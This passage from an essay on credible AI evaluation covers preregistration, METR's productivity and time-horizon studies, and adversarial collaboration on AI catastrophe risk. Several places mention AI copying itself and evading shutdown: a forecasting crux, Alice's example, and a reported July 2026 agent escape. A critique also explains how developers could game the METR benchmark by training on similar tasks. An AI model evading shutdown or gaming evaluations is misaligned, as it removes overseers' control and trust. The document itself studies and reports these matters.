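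Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be none because the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the later of two days when nobody had asked them to change their diet, which was about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 models and recorded which combinations produced a false finding on each model. In March 2026 they preregistered the procedure, then ran the same combinations on six qualifying models released afterwards. Across all 20 models, in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diets, a combination that had produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next model released.

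The preregistered test used the first of the six new models. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not do so on the new one. That is a small sample, and roughly a quarter of the false findings across all 20 models survived. Thomas and colleagues were also studying AI as a tool for labeling data, whereas an evaluation tests the AI itself. Prompts that suit an old model may bring out less of what a new one can do, so a safety tester would want to add a fresh allotment of practice hours. The method also can't help someone who has to judge a model this week. But the wait for a new model is usually short, since six qualifying ones had come out by the time the paper appeared in June.

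An easier safeguard is to commit in advance to repeating the evaluation. The protocol for *Qistas* (2026), a fairness evaluation, requires two complete runs of every system, and a hypothesis counts as supported only if it passes in both. This guards against chance variation in a model's answers, but a slanted question will be just as slanted in the second run.

### Whether it makes results less biased

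The evidence that preregistration reduces bias is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. If preregistration stops people from manufacturing results, the preregistered studies should have had fewer positive findings and smaller effects. They had neither, and they contained no fewer statistical errors. However, more of them included an advance calculation of how many participants were needed, and their samples were typically larger.

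The preregistered studies' larger samples may have hidden some of the benefit of preregistration. A bigger study is more likely to detect a real effect, so these studies could have had fewer false positives and still reported as many positive results overall. Van den Akker and colleagues found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking, but this does not rule out that it does.

The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, examined 4,810 drug trials on the main American registry, counting a trial as preregistered if its sponsor had registered it by the day it started. If researchers report honestly, the number of results should change smoothly around the 5 percent threshold. Among trials that were not preregistered, there was a jump in main results that just reached significance, which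 suggests that somebody had pushed results over the threshold or hidden near misses. There was no such jump among preregistered trials. Secondary results, which matter less to a drug's success, showed no jump in either group.

Sponsors who preregister may simply be more honest, so Decker and Ottaviani also compared trials by the same sponsor. The difference remained, which makes it more likely that preregistration itself helps, though they acknowledge that they had no randomized evidence.

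They also summarize less encouraging work. One study found that preregistration by itself made no difference to signs of p-hacking in experiments published in leading economics journals, though experiments with a complete analysis plan showed fewer. Another found no evidence that medical journals had reduced publication bias by requiring preregistration. But a third found that preregistration reduced the tendency of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials to favor their sponsors. Of all this evidence, that finding comes closest to addressing a charge of bias, but it concerns financial interests, and none of these studies measured ideology.

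Some of the disappointing results may be due to researchers not following their plans. Field and colleagues cite an examination of 27 preregistered studies, none of which fully followed its plan. A plan still helps if researchers disclose what they changed. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, found that AI models withhold from patients medical information that they would give to doctors. His plan excluded pilot data from the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores in one of his two sets of ratings came from a pilot, which he reports as a deviation. He also reports that the data did not support a registered hypothesis that models with more safety training would show a bigger gap, and that five models were too few to test it properly.

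Registered reports probably do more than preregistration alone, because reviewers can improve the plan. According to the Center for Open Science, which promotes them, reviewers in one study rated registered reports higher on average than comparable papers on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for the rigor of the methods and slight for the novelty of the question. Researchers who volunteer for the extra scrutiny may be more careful to begin with, so the format may not explain all of the advantage.

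### Whether it makes people believe them

Field and colleagues tested whether preregistration makes academics trust a finding more. They asked psychology researchers to rate, from 1 to 9, their trust in an invented study in which people who had taken caffeine made more mistakes when rotating objects in their heads. Some raters read that there was no documented plan, some that the author had posted a plan online, and some that a journal had accepted the plan before the study began. Field and colleagues also varied whether the author was a trusted past collaborator or a stranger.

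An earlier pilot had produced extremely strong evidence that preregistration raises trust, but the main experiment did not confirm it. Of the 654 people who finished, 445 failed questions that checked whether they had noticed the relevant details, and the plan required excluding them. That left 209, with 12 in each of the two preregistration groups. Field and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two rival explanations fit the data. The explanation that preregistration made no difference fit slightly better, but not by enough to settle the question.

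At a reviewer's suggestion, they also analyzed everyone who had finished, and labeled that analysis exploratory. Average trust on a nine-point scale was about 4.9 with no plan, 5.3 with a posted plan and 5.2 with a registered report, and the Bayes factor was again inconclusive. Even if the differences are real, they are less than half a point.

The most striking result may be that 68 percent of participants failed the checks. Confusing questions could explain some of the failures. But if professional researchers can read that a study was preregistered and forget it a minute later, most readers will probably overlook a line about preregistration at the bottom of an AI evaluation.

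Field's experiment also provides little evidence about how opponents react to preregistration, since hardly anyone has a political reason to reject a finding about caffeine. Someone who already distrusts the authors may take the plan as proof that they had nothing to hide, or may suspect that they tested the model privately first. An experiment could test whether preregistration makes skeptics more trusting by showing them all the same unwelcome AI result, with a preregistration for some and without one for others.

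The experiment was itself a registered report, so the journal published its ambiguous result. Without the journal's advance commitment to publish, Field and colleagues might have been tempted to publish only their impressive pilot.

### METR's developer trial

A trial that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, ran in early 2025 shows how much an organization can gain by recording expectations first, even without a full preregistration. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly worked on large public software projects. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

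Across 246 tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. METR had also asked outside experts for forecasts while the trial was running. Economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

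The paper doesn't mention a preregistered analysis plan, and METR had some freedom in its methods. After 25 tasks it dropped its original method of randomizing, although leaving those tasks out gives a slowdown of 20 percent. A simple comparison of average times gives 34 percent, but METR reported a smaller figure because the tasks with AI had turned out slightly harder. Other methods of analysis gave similar answers. The forecasts can't rule out a biased analysis, but they show that the result surprised nearly everyone.

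Reporting a slowdown also went against METR's supposed lean. METR (2025) explained that many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity is unprepared, and that it had recently published evidence of rapid progress. It considered a headline about developers overestimating AI, which had stronger statistical support, but chose "AI Slows Down Developers". This was partly because its staff might be wrong about AI, in which case playing down the slowdown would mislead people. An organization can make this decision easier by drafting a headline for each possible result before the data arrive.

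Skeptics were quick to accept the result. One programmer, who had spent a month on AI-assisted coding, reposted the abstract under the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and noticed plenty of people saying "I told you so". The programmer, whose own experience contradicted the finding, pointed to the small and unusual sample. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the work even though the result surprised him and he often complains about AI studies. One of the 16 developers, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found the slowdown plausible but expected people to misread it. These individual posts don't show how typical each reaction was, or whether the skeptics now trust METR more when it warns about AI.

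METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI among developers from the original trial, and 4 percent less among new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. It called the data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of developers said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and is now considering other designs, such as giving everyone fixed tasks.

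METR rejected numbers that pointed in the direction its staff expected, so it would be hard to accuse it of hiding an unwelcome result. An evaluator who rejected data after an unwelcome result might be suspected of hiding it. Evaluators should therefore state in advance, in their plan, what would make the data unusable, for example more than a fifth of the participants holding back tasks.

The caveats did not spread as widely as the results. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected posts claiming that METR had found an 18 percent boost. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes seeing the 2025 result "all over the place" but coming across the February update only some time later.

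In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial, in which developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. But AI tools have improved greatly since the trial, and the 19 percent slowdown it found no longer fairly describes their effect on programmers.

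## Designing the test with critics: adversarial collaboration

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing its results, but they still choose the question themselves. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect different results design the study together and agree beforehand on which results would support each side. If the institute with the office benchmark had let its skeptics help pick the 200 tasks, they would have had little reason to complain afterwards that it had picked tasks models do well.

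Adversarial collaboration is mostly associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recalls a 2003 essay in which he lamented that scientific disputes without rules become bitter and unproductive. Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, credits him with coining the term in that essay, although he had already used it in the subtitle of a 2001 paper. Researchers with conflicting findings about goal setting designed decisive experiments together as early as 1988. The method is still rare. Lee, in *Adversarial Collaborations*, mentions a list of 60 debates in the behavioral sciences that he and three colleagues think would benefit from it.

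### The procedure

The psychologist Cory Clark, who has taken part in several adversarial collaborations, warns in slides published by the American Society for Nutrition (2022) that they take longer and break down more often than ordinary studies. Most of her advice is about what to decide before collecting data.

The choice of opponent matters most. It should be someone their own side respects, because otherwise that side will disown the result. Leading figures in a dispute may refuse, particularly if they suspect their theory will fail. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, suggest recruiting their less prominent collaborators instead. This gets the study done, but in the dispute over AI a faction could easily say that a little-known collaborator doesn't speak for it.

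The two sides then have to describe their disagreement in words that both accept. In doing so, the institute and its skeptics would have found that they were asking different questions about the number of attempts. The two sides also need to agree on measures. In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, an adversarial collaboration on 194 psychology articles, people from across the political spectrum rated how slanted each article was, so neither camp decided alone what counted as slanted.

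Each side writes down what it predicts. Suppose the institute expects the model to beat the workers by 10 points on a fresh set of tasks, and the skeptics expect the workers to win by 5. They could agree that any lead above 2.5 points for the model, halfway between the predictions, counts for the institute. If the model and the workers each get about half the tasks right, luck typically moves the lead by about 5 points on a 200-task benchmark. Even if one side's prediction is exactly right, the result would favor the other side about one time in fifteen. With 800 tasks, this would happen less than one time in 700, so both sides have a reason to insist on the bigger test.

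A neutral referee settles arguments over the design and keeps the project moving. Three referees who spoke to Isch and colleagues described pausing heated meetings and splitting the two sides into separate email threads. One kept herself blind to participants' conditions until she had analyzed the data and written up the results.

Before the data arrive, the two sides should also agree on the analysis, on who will be an author and on publishing whatever the results. Several of the scholars recommended putting this agreement in writing, and one described it "almost as a contract". A registered report strengthens it because the journal also promises to publish. The hardest thing to settle in advance is how to write about a disagreement that remains after the data are in. One workable arrangement is to write the methods and results jointly and let each side sign its own interpretation, so that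 nobody has to choose between endorsing a reading they reject and holding up the paper.

### What participants say about it

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 researchers from 18 adversarial collaborations, nearly all in psychology and economics, and 29, from 13 projects, answered. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary study of the same size, mainly because of long arguments over methods. But when asked about personal conflict, they most often reported none. A majority thought the finished study was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions.

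They were less likely to have changed their minds. About a third said they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results had supported their opponent's view more than their own. Five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like motivated reasoning, though people whose theories did well may also have been more willing to answer.

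The survey is decent evidence that people who finish a collaboration are glad they did it. But nobody who had abandoned one replied, so the survey can't show how often the method fails or how unpleasant the failures are. Clark and Tetlock also promote adversarial collaboration, and one of their own projects was on their contact list.

Its best evidence on bias comes from the referees. They could see which choices each team would have made alone, and thought those choices would often have led to confident and contradictory papers. Many participants also became more skeptical of behavioral science after seeing how easily a study's design can favor a conclusion. The choice of analysis can also favor one. If Borjas and Breznau had agreed with their critics beforehand on which analyses to run, at least one side would have had to explain the outcome.

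### Conservatives and rigid thinking

In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) examined whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, a question that invites charges of ideological bias. Many psychologists believe they do. Others think both sides are equally rigid about different things, or that people at the political extremes are more rigid. The team included people who had published in favor of each view.

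The team first had to agree on what rigidity is. They listed 44 measures that researchers had used, and each member independently rated every measure for quality and for whether it was mixed up with ideology itself. The only measure they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for or against it. They counted people who moved less toward the evidence as more rigid.

A bad choice of examples could still have favored one side, so the team tested pairs of political statements on about 2,000 Americans. One pair was about whether the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and whether state economies do better under Republican governors. The team kept pairs in which liberals leaned toward one statement and conservatives toward the other, and dropped any source of evidence that one side trusted much more than the other. The moderator who did all the analysis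 had not helped design the study or published a leading paper for any of the three views.

*Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* (Dolan, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants, in which conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. If so, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51 percent of the time. People with extreme views were also slightly more rigid than moderates, though less consistently. In the first study, a large increase in conservatism or extremism (one standard deviation) changed people's updating by less than 1.5 points on a 200-point scale.

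The team had deliberately not agreed beforehand on how big an effect would matter, which was probably a mistake, because all three camps could then accept the outcome. The lead author, Shauna Bowes, told Dolan that there was some support for rigidity on the right and at the extremes, but that the effects were so small that one could reasonably read them as support for symmetry. The College Fix's *Professors study disputes long standing claim conservatives are more rigid thinkers* presented the work as a challenge to the older view, and quoted Clark as saying that conservatives were only sometimes more rigid, and only very slightly. The project still narrowed the dispute, because anyone who calls conservatives rigid now has to explain why the effect nearly vanished on a measure that their own side had approved.

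Requiring unanimity also limited the finding to one measure. The team threw out the other 43, and critics can say that the interesting kind of rigidity was among them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, describes a related problem. Each theory needs a prediction for every experiment, so the rivals may settle on tests that are peripheral to their disagreement. This problem is serious for AI, because a doomer and a skeptic could design a fair test of today's models that might tell them little about whether much more capable systems would be dangerous.

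### Two camps on AI catastrophe

The most thorough attempt at adversarial collaboration in AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test forecasts. It had already run a tournament in which four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views on threats to humanity (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). One explanation was that the participants had never properly engaged with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) tested this by bringing together a smaller group for longer.

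They recruited 11 skeptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

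For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they were supposed to summarize each other's views. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

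| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The skeptics had little to do with the drop in the concerned group's forecasts. Six members of the group lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and AI regulation was suddenly in the news.

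The groups still disagreed by a factor of more than 100, and misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this gap either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. The skeptics argued that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong by 2100. The concerned group argued that controlling very capable systems is an unsolved problem and that companies have strong incentives to be careless.

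The skeptics were also more worried than their label suggests. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups gave similar chances, 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned, that within a thousand years AI would cause at least one of several disasters, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics.

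Much of the disagreement therefore concerned timing and how far to trust long theoretical arguments about events that have never happened. This result does not fit well with either the charge that doomers are driven by ideology or the charge that skeptics are in denial.

### Finding the cruxes and valuing them

A crux is a question on which the two sides disagree and whose answer would change their view of the larger dispute. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 candidates that would have an answer by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising ones into 33 precise questions. People spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From those answers, the researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't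 happen.

They then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. Let *p* be someone's current estimate of the risk, *c* the chance they give the event, and *p₁* and *p₀* their estimates of the risk if the event does or doesn't happen. The value is

*c* × D(*p₁*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p₀*, *p*),

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), with logarithms to base 10. D measures how much better the new estimate *q* should score than the old estimate *p*, if *q* is right. An event that would change the estimate a lot is worth little if it is very unlikely.

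Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28 percent if that happened and fall to 15.7 percent if it didn't. The answer to this question is expected to give her 0.0045 units of information, compared with 0.217 for learning whether the catastrophe will occur, or about 2 percent of the most she could get. The best questions for the concerned group had about the same value.

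People who are already confident have little to learn by this measure. Perfect knowledge of the future would be worth 0.24 to someone whose forecast is 25 percent, but only 0.0034 to someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent.

The table shows median answers to some of the most informative questions. Before the event, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 25 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.1 percent.

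| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
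| Major powers formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

Each group would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. The concerned group would become far less worried if well-known safety researchers became less worried, while the skeptics wouldn't react at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that something important had happened, but neither group put much weight on the judgment of people who reason like the other.

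The question about METR would do the most to bring the groups together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. A positive finding would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten but leave the median concerned participant's estimate unchanged, partly because some thought it reassuring that evaluators had caught the problem in time. Most of the expected agreement would come from a negative finding, because the concerned median would fall to about 23 percent if no evaluator had found these abilities by 2030.

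A typical pair differed by 22.7 percentage points, and knowing the answer would narrow that gap by only about one point on average. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the kind of event the question is about, but the question resolves positively only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities.

The answers were also unstable. When members of the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about two AI incidents with growing numbers of deaths, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if those incidents occurred was 37 percent. When they spent an hour on a more careful version, it was 17 percent, which was lower than their starting estimate. Individual answers to the careful version ranged from 6 to 90 percent. With 22 participants, most of the cruxes can't be ranked reliably. Nobody knows whether people update the way they predict they will.

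### Why shared evidence may not close the gap

The groups changed their views so little partly because they mostly exchanged arguments they could have read elsewhere. But new evidence might not have brought their views closer either, even if they had agreed completely on what it meant.

By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds equal their old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone at 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. Someone at 0.12 percent has odds of about 1 to 832, which become 10 to 832, or about 1.2 percent. Both have updated correctly, and the gap has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

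| Shared evidence | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% |
| 10 times likelier if the danger is real | 71% | 1.2% |
| 100 times likelier | 96% | 11% |
| 1,000 times likelier | 99.6% | 55% |
| 10 times likelier if the danger is not real | 2.4% | 0.012% |

The ratio of their odds stays at about 208 in every row because both sides multiply their odds by the same number. In percentage points, alarming evidence widens the gap between them until there is an enormous amount of it, while reassuring evidence narrows the gap quickly. A skeptic who barely reacts to a frightening evaluation and a doomer who treats it as nearly conclusive may therefore both be reasoning well from different starting points. An onlooker who judges them by the gap between their final estimates will wrongly conclude that at least one of them is ignoring the evidence.

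In practice, skeptics and concerned participants also disagree about what the evidence means. The median skeptic thought the METR finding would be about ten times more likely if a catastrophe were coming, as in the example. The median concerned participant thought it would be equally likely either way. An evaluator should therefore ask critics beforehand how strongly each possible result would count as evidence, and record their answers. Agreement on this is probably a more realistic goal than agreement on the final probability.

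### Which critics were in the room

Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants and provided the skeptics' preparatory reading. Critics who already distrust effective altruist money could object to all three. The objection has limited force, because the skeptics hardly changed their forecasts and the concerned group lowered theirs, which would disappoint a funder that wanted alarming numbers.

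The choice of skeptics matters more. Rosenberg and colleagues picked them from the earlier tournament for their low forecasts, good explanations and cooperative manner. This made them good opponents for a serious discussion, but they didn't represent any faction, and none was a public critic of the AI safety movement. Someone who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, or that doomers want to regulate their rivals out of business, probably wouldn't feel represented by nine superforecasters. The forecasts also can't serve as a survey of expert opinion, since the researchers recruited people because their views were far apart. The participants remained anonymous and the institute wrote the report, so no well-known skeptic has put their name to it.

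Later attempts have mostly involved joint writing rather than joint testing. In November 2025 the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", published a list of points on which they agreed. Unlike the participants in the 2023 project, both sides are prominent enough for their followers to notice, but the list doesn't commit either side to a test that could go against them.

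In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a climate science review that critics had written on their own. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen the five researchers, all longtime critics of mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and the Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to repeal the legal basis for its climate rules. Wright said he wanted to encourage debate, and the department invited public comments.

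More than 85 climate scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a critique of over 400 pages, accusing the five of selective quotation and basic errors. Two environmental groups sued, citing a law that requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership. The department disbanded the group in September.

Defenders of the report can say that it balanced official assessments whose authors nearly all accept the mainstream view. That is a fair reason to include critics, and it would also have been a reason for an adversarial collaboration. The five could have agreed with their opponents on which records to use and what each side expected them to show. Instead, each camp wrote its own document and chose its own evidence, so a reader without training in climate science could only compare the number of signatures. Critics are more persuasive when they risk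 being proved wrong, as the Berkeley Earth project did by rebuilding the global temperature record. A government that appointed only doomers, or only accelerationists, to assess AI would have the same problem as the Department of Energy.

### Whether readers trust the result more

Supporters of adversarial collaboration often say it will restore public trust. American Scientist's summary says it can help do so, and the University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project calls the openness of such projects essential to re-establishing trust in the behavioral sciences. No published experiment seems to have tested this by showing readers the same finding with and without an opponent as coauthor.

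The closest evidence concerns experts who discuss both sides of a question. *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions?* reports that two-sided discussions contribute to experts' trustworthiness. However, readers of these discussions made no more use of the experts' information in their own written answers than other readers did. If adversarial collaborations work the same way, they may improve the collaborators' reputations more than they change anyone's mind about AI.

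Skeptics in the forecasting project expected to take a warning seriously if superforecasters endorsed it, but not to be swayed if safety researchers changed their minds. This suggests that an institute reporting a dangerous capability would gain little from adding another worried expert to the author list. It would do better to find one critic whom the skeptics already quote and get that critic's prediction in writing before the test.

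## Publishing data, code and incident evidence

Most critics of an AI result have no say in how the study was designed, but they can check the result if the researchers publish enough for someone else to repeat the analysis. Publishing everything is rarely wise, because test questions can end up in a model's training data, a detailed account of an attack can help other attackers, and victims may not want anyone to know that they were hacked.

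### What to release and what to hold back

Pollsters have had disclosure rules for decades. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), their professional body, requires members who publish a poll to disclose who paid for it, who carried it out, the exact questions, how and when they reached people, the sample size, the weighting and the poll's limitations. Members have 30 days to answer requests for further details. AAPOR also expects them to share anonymized data on request, though they can withhold it for up to a year. The rules cover only disclosure, so a badly designed poll can satisfy all of them.

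In February 2009 AAPOR found that Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University had violated its code by refusing to give it basic facts about the method of a survey he had led in Iraq. The survey had produced a politically contentious estimate of about 655,000 excess deaths after the 2003 invasion. AAPOR did not rule on whether the estimate was right. Later that month the university announced that Burnham's interviewers had broken the approved plan by writing down many respondents' names, which could have put people in danger. The university also compared the original forms with the data files and found that they matched.

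AI researchers have more to protect than pollsters do, so they need more ways to release part of the evidence.

| Result | Release | Hold back | Partial measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Scores on every task, prompts, settings, scoring code, and how people performed | Questions and answers that a model could train on | Publish a sample of the tasks, describe the rest, and release everything when the benchmark retires |
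| Forecast or survey | Exact questions, each person's answers, response rate, and the code that combines the answers | Names, and details that would identify someone who was promised anonymity | Give broad job categories instead of employers |
| Incident | Timeline, numbers of attempts and successes, what people did and what the AI did, and how the investigators know | Victims' names, flaws nobody has fixed yet, and working attack code | Brief defenders privately, and let an outsider see everything and report whether the public account is fair |

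For a forecast, the individual answers are the most important data to publish. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 17 percent. The geometric mean of their odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives about 4 percent. If an institute publishes only one of these figures, readers may suspect that it chose the one it liked. Publishing all five forecasts lets readers calculate the other figures themselves.

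Testers who must keep a benchmark secret can publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file of tasks. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string. When the testers eventually release the tasks, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the models were tested on those tasks. Until then, readers can't judge whether the tasks are any good.

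Sometimes someone other than the evaluator decides what stays secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so although readers still have to take its word for much of the assessment, they know which parts those are.

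### METR's time horizon

METR also produces one of the most argued-about charts in AI. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. David Rein of METR gave examples in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds, writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal codes for words have been scrambled takes about eight hours.

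METR has skilled people attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or estimates the time if there are no successful attempts. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The chance that a model completes a task is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ is the S-shaped function that CAISI also used, *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

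METR originally estimated that the time horizon of frontier AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Investors and campaigners for an AI slowdown have both cited the trend, so critics from several factions have had reasons to attack it. Anyone who wants to challenge it can download the analysis code and raw data from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements.

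In late 2025 a researcher did this for *How to game the METR plot*. The leading models' horizons that year fell between one and four hours, and METR's original data had only 14 tasks of that length. If a model's true success rate is 50 percent, chance alone will typically move its score on 14 tasks by about 13 percentage points. METR's curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, but these can affect the estimate in odd ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved around 60 percent of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range. That range had only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and the researcher suspected Anthropic had avoided training on such contests.

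The researcher also pointed out that METR had published the topics of its tasks, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training them on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR's openness had let the researcher count the tasks, but it had also made the benchmark easier to game.

The researcher still suspected that METR's formula produced an exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the comments with a different curve that gave the same trend. The employee explained that the trend came from the data, because the tasks' lengths were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rose at a steady rate. Another commenter had reached a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. The researcher then wrote of "updating toward the logistic fit not mattering", but still thought the choice of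 topics was a problem. METR probably could not have won even this small concession without releasing the data.

One of the measure's main authors also described its limits on METR's website. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The author still stood by the long-run doubling rate, which depends much less on any one model's score.

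### Where METR's critics went next

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, came closer to a charge of bias. He objected that METR had recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which rewarded slowness. They could also earn bonuses for speed, but he thought these were too uncertain to matter. When METR compared them with engineers who maintained the software in question, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. If the human times are too long, the AI looks more capable than it is.

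Witkin used METR's public files to identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks from its largest source. Eleven of those groups had published solutions and another ten had published questions, so he suspected that models had memorized some of the answers. He also argued that METR's confidence intervals left out uncertainty about how long the tasks took humans, and that intervals for those times would be enormous.

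Others have since quantified two of his objections. In March METR (2026) reported that the questions and solutions for about 15 percent of its current tasks were public, and recalculated the horizons without them. For most models the result changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspected that the drop came from a few optimization problems that suited the model. That is plausible, but it also supports the complaint that a few tasks can change a horizon substantially.

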